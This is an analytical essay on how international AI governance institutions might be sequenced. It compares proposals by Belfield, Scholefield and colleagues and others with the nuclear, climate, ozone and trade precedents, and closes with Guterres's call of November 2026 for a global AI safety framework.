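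So the functions that most deserve more attention are early warning, independent investigation and oversight of unreleased models. But much of the evidence comes from one company in one year, and other companies may have had incidents they did not disclose. There is also little evidence about military AI, because governments keep failures secret, or about a powerful central institution, because none exists yet. That lack of evidence is not a reason to ignore either risk.

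Cartels and awareness-raising bodies can be left off the list until someone makes a serious case for them. Incident notification and independent investigation should have their own entries, because a scientific panel or a standards body can do its job well without providing either. Financing, control and the rules for changing a mandate are better treated as questions to ask about every proposal, whatever its function.

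## In what order do proposals say the institutions should be built?

Most typologies describe institutions as they would be once finished, but not how states would build them. The order matters because one institution may need another's work. For example, inspectors need a standard to inspect against, and nobody can write a useful standard for testing models until someone has worked out how to test them. *International AI Institutions* raises one question of this kind, whether an informal club would be enough at first, but leaves it for later research.

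Some proposals do specify an order. They follow five main patterns:

- An informal body comes before a formal organization. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want their International AI Organisation to start with little formality. The precedent is trade, where the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 eventually led to the WTO in 1995.
- Science comes before rules. Pouget and Dennis, whom *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites, call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity.
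- A framework convention comes before its protocols, as with the ozone layer.
- A small club comes before wide membership. PauseAI, for instance, would start with the United States and China, then add the EU.
- A commitment takes effect when a stated condition is met, such as a training run above a certain size or a worrying test result.

A plan can combine several of these approaches, but states will know when to move to the next stage only if the plan includes a condition for doing so. If science comes before rules, for example, the plan needs to specify how much agreement among scientists is enough. Otherwise, a government that dislikes the rules can keep asking for another report.

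The trade precedent shows that a weak organization can grow, but not that soft law becomes binding, because GATT was a binding agreement from the start. States also didn't choose the order in advance. In the 1940s they planned a formal International Trade Organization and meant GATT as a stopgap, but the US Congress never approved the organization, so states relied on GATT for nearly half a century.

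### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposes four institutions that would support one another, and divides the path to each into numbered phases.

| Institution | Main precedent | Early phases | Later phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Other high-risk industries | Companies notify the government before large training runs and report on their security | Regulators approve training runs and releases, and audit data centres |
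| International AI Agency | IAEA | National institutes test new models and share methods; AI summits agree on safeguards | The agency checks companies' published policies, then tries remote monitoring and audits |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Non-Proliferation Treaty | A registry tracks advanced chips; auditors make random checks | Chips carry security features; states outside the agency cannot import them in large quantities |
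| Allied public-private partnership | Joint Strike Fighter programme | The United States and its allies build one computing cluster and train one model | The partnership grows, absorbs other frontier projects and negotiates monitoring with adversaries |

Access to advanced chips is the incentive that links the four institutions. A company that ignored domestic rules could lose the right to buy large numbers of chips, and so could a state that stayed outside the agency. Private developers would have a reason to join the partnership because chipmakers would sell to it first. Belfield expects this leverage to last because chips go out of date within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile. The registry could begin with reports from only six companies.

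The phases are ordered within each of the four institutions but not across them. Some phases depend on those of another institution, so a government could not finish one institution before starting the next. The chips agreement can exclude a state only after the agency has decided who complies, so its last phase has to wait for the agency's monitoring. The agency's last phase includes checking that nobody has tampered with the security features on chips, which the chips agreement must first introduce.

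Belfield rarely states what would start a new phase. Domestic rules would tighten "over time" as systems become more capable. The conditions for expanding the partnership are clearer. Its members would decide on each new cluster separately, roughly every one to two years, and continue only if the last one had gone well. CERN grew similarly, one accelerator at a time.

In the 2024 paper, Belfield expected the whole process to take years or decades. Belfield thought the first steps had already been taken and would create pressure to close loopholes and harmonize standards. The proposal built on US reporting duties, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the executive order behind them was revoked in January 2025. The AI summits, which were supposed to agree on safeguards, shifted their focus to economic opportunity. The network of testing institutes survived, and California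 passed its own law on frontier developers, so some of the expected pressure exists, though it did not protect the first steps from a change of government.

This order also creates a difficulty with China. The agency would probably begin with US allies only, and agreements with adversaries are the partnership's final phase. By then the allies would have concentrated the most advanced AI in their own project and asked China to accept the result. A similar objection helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Belfield replies that the chips agreement would at least offer China a way out of existing export controls, and that a joint project could reassure rivals more easily than a secret national one. Both are reasonable grounds for China to prefer this plan to a worse one, but neither explains why China would wait for it.

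### A treaty with conditions

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". Its rules would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and development of such a model would have to pause if it were found to pose an unacceptable risk. They leave it to AI safety institutes to set and revise the computation threshold.

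Above the threshold, the obligations would fall on several groups:

- Developers would let public bodies test their models during development, with access to some or all of the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check their security and risk management.
- Cloud companies would verify who their customers are and report how much computing power they use.
- States would track sales of AI chips, look for undeclared data centres, accept inspections, and make sure that developers paused when required.
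- Safety institutes would approve the timing of tests and judge whether the risk was acceptable.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would not exempt an international laboratory. The proposal depends on both the United States and China joining. An international institution might carry out the inspections, since rivals would trust it more than they trust each other, but creating one is optional.

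Scholefield and colleagues think governments could already require security audits, checks on cloud customers and incident reports, before the treaty is in place. They want incident reporting early because people may respond only to concrete harm, and a record of harm could build support for stronger measures. This order is politically realistic, but it would work poorly if the first serious incident were a catastrophe.

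The second trigger does not cover cases where an institute is unsure. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. Uncertainty could be the usual result, because the same review describes the testing of models as an immature science. The UK institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom the review cites, adds that failing a test for a dangerous capability is good evidence that a model lacks it, but passing does not prove that the model is dangerous in practice. Requiring development to stop until the institutes are convinced would close the gap, but this rule would be much stricter and harder to negotiate.

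It is also unclear who could order a pause. The paper's summary gives the network of institutes that authority, but the detailed provisions leave enforcement to states. Since institutes may have full access only to models built in their own countries, the US institute might have to rule on an American company's model while China waited for its decision. The existing network does not include China, so it would have to admit China or work with an equivalent Chinese body before it could oversee this treaty.

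The word "conditional" therefore describes what states must do after joining. No condition in the proposal would bring them to sign.

### Other plans and their triggers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical path, which it does not recommend as such, that starts with the United States and China and gradually brings in other states. In the first stage, the two countries' leaders would jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. These promises would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about AI and nuclear weapons. They would limit how governments use AI but would not slow its development, so preventing superintelligence would depend mostly on later stages.

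*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an agreement that starts with restrictions. The first stage would last until states had specified how prepared the world must be before they relax the limits. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, by contrast, put no binding limits on emissions in its first stage. The paper justifies the reverse order by arguing that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. Living under the restrictions would also show how they affect research on preparedness, which could make the specification more accurate.

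Here the trigger releases states from a commitment instead of imposing one. This makes delay less dangerous, because the restrictions stay in force while diplomats argue. But it also gives states that benefit from the restrictions a reason to prolong the argument. A government that is behind in AI, for example, might delay agreeing that the world is ready.

The table compares these plans with two older ones, by Tolga Bilge and by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, that use thresholds as steps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews both older plans, among others.

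| Plan | First step | Later steps | What starts the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Domestic rules and tests by national institutes | Agency, chips agreement and allied partnership | Mostly unstated; the partnership grows if its pilot succeeds |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits, customer checks and incident reports at home | Treaty that includes the United States and China | Computing threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk |
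| *Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | US–China promises on the use of AI | Wider membership | Greater transparency and confidence |
| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | Restrictions | Relaxation | A specification of adequate preparedness, then evidence that the world meets it |
| Bilge | A joint laboratory builds models above 10²³ operations | Ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations | Computing thresholds |
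| Cass-Beggs and others | A joint laboratory builds models above a "tolerable" level of risk | Ban above an "unacceptable" level, until adequate safety mechanisms exist | A judgment about risk |

A numerical threshold is the easiest trigger to apply, but it goes out of date quickly. Bilge's ban would begin at only 25% more computation than Belfield gives for GPT-4, a model from the early 2020s. A judgment about risk stays useful for longer, but states have to agree on who makes it. Scholefield and colleagues use a numerical threshold to decide which models to examine and a judgment to decide which to stop, which is probably the best way to combine the two.

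### How long did the precedents take?

Supporters of gradual building usually point to the IAEA. Its history does show a weak institution becoming stronger, over forty years.

| Field | First step | Later steps | Time from first step to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA founded, 1957 | First safeguards document, 1961; Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968; stronger verification powers, 1997 | 40 years |
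| Climate | IPCC founded, 1988 | Framework convention, 1992; Kyoto Protocol, 1997, in force 2005 | 17 years |
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987, in force 1989 | 4 years |
| Trade | GATT, 1947 | WTO, 1995 | 48 years |

The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield notes. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty then required states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's checks, and a model agreement for inspections followed in the early 1970s. But Iraq, a party to the treaty, hid a weapons programme from inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, states agreed in 1997 to give the agency stronger powers to look for undeclared activities.

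The agency's existence was not enough to make states give it new powers. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz summarizes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The 1997 reform followed a failure. Founding the agency in 1957 was still useful, because states had somewhere to put new powers once they wanted them.

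The wait also had a downside, as France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, after states had founded the agency but before they agreed on the treaty.

The climate case gives qualified support to putting science first. Nearly two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC. States adopted a framework convention only four years after the IPCC was created, but the convention's first protocol with binding targets took another thirteen years to enter into force. Better science helped states agree that there was a problem, but it helped much less in settling who should pay for the remedy.

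The scientific stage has already been shorter for AI than it was for climate, since the first full International AI Safety Report appeared fourteen months after states asked for it. If AI follows the climate pattern, the stages after it will be slower.

The ozone case is the most encouraging, because states took only two years to move from a convention without binding cuts to a protocol that had them. They dealt with fewer producers than climate negotiators did, and industry could develop substitutes. The largest AI developers are also few, but it is harder to imagine a safer substitute for a frontier model that their governments would value just as much.

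### Is gradual building too slow for AI?

In the optimistic view, institutions gain power by starting small. States join because the first commitments are modest, then find reasons to strengthen them. The IAEA began with narrow rules and now has 178 member states, by Belfield's count. If its founders had insisted on the 1997 inspection rules from the start, many governments would probably have stayed out.

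The other reading is that AI is developing too quickly for states to build institutions slowly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it would grow 256-fold in four years, the time the IAEA took to adopt its first safeguards document. A model's danger does not rise in proportion to the computation used to train it, but rules written for one generation of models could become irrelevant before states had finished testing them.

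The same paper assesses twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware and finds that those most useful for checking compliance with a treaty are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the necessary features, and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. If firms started in January 2027, the features would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. Chip production may become less concentrated in the meantime, which would make it harder to require the features.

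This is a serious problem for Belfield's plan, since both the chips agreement and the agency's audits would use such features, but less so for an agreement that begins with weaker checks. Cloud companies already hold billing records that show who is using how many chips and for how long. Software can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, though nobody has properly tested it against people trying to hide what they are doing. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it cannot alone show what the computers are doing.

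The two readings are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, at least for verification. States could use the available checks first and strengthen them later, as the IAEA did, while funding the slow hardware research now. They shouldn't leave that research until a treaty requires it, because a delay of five to eight years would be much worse than the loss of some research money by countries that never sign one.

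Building institutions gradually is still risky if a single AI system could cause a catastrophe before they gain stronger powers. In that case, starting with restrictions is safer, provided that the countries with leading developers accept them, and there is little sign that they would. But political conditions can change quickly. Hatz recounts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered plans for nuclear control that would normally have seemed extreme. Most of these plans failed, but the fact that governments considered them is a reason to design the later stages early, in case an accident or a breakthrough makes governments willing to skip steps.

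### The call of November 2026

Accounts differ on what António Guterres asked for at the Barbados summit of 23 November 2026. The Express Tribune quotes him as asking states to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which republishes a UN report, he called on them to "begin discussions" on one, a request they could satisfy by holding a meeting.

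The multilateral framework Guterres called for would include common safety measures and tests, transparency requirements, and help for countries that could not implement it alone. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

His speech to the Security Council the next day implies that science should come before rules, and general commitments before detailed ones. According to Xinhua, he said states should use the UN scientific panel's evidence and the Global Dialogue to agree on baselines for frontier systems, methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and safeguards, and to work towards the framework and its oversight. The UN had already begun in this order. The timeline in *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by the UN information centre UNRIC, puts the panel's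 warning of possible catastrophic harm in June 2026, just before the first Dialogue in July.

Guterres wants a "globally inclusive" framework rather than one that starts with a small club. He said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. At the same summit, French President Emmanuel Macron came closer to the club approach. By his account, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles to enter markets. Macron's approach could start sooner and would penalize companies that stay out, but Guterres's has a better claim to represent the countries affected.

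Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in September Guterres had asked for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards. This hints at a trigger, but he gave no threshold. He also warned that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, which suggests that verification should come early. For autonomous weapons he wants a different order, with negotiations on a legally binding instrument starting urgently.

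A non-binding framework with common testing methods is a plausible result within a year, by the November 2027 deadline, but a treaty is not. The Dialogue meets again in May 2027, about halfway to the deadline, which gives states an obvious place to negotiate. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the United States and China have shown little wish to be bound. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

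Independent oversight is the part most likely to be delayed. If states adopt the framework but postpone oversight, they will be roughly where the IAEA's members were in 1957, with a shared purpose but no agreed rules for checking on one another. It would then help if the text set a date or condition for establishing oversight, which the call does not yet do.
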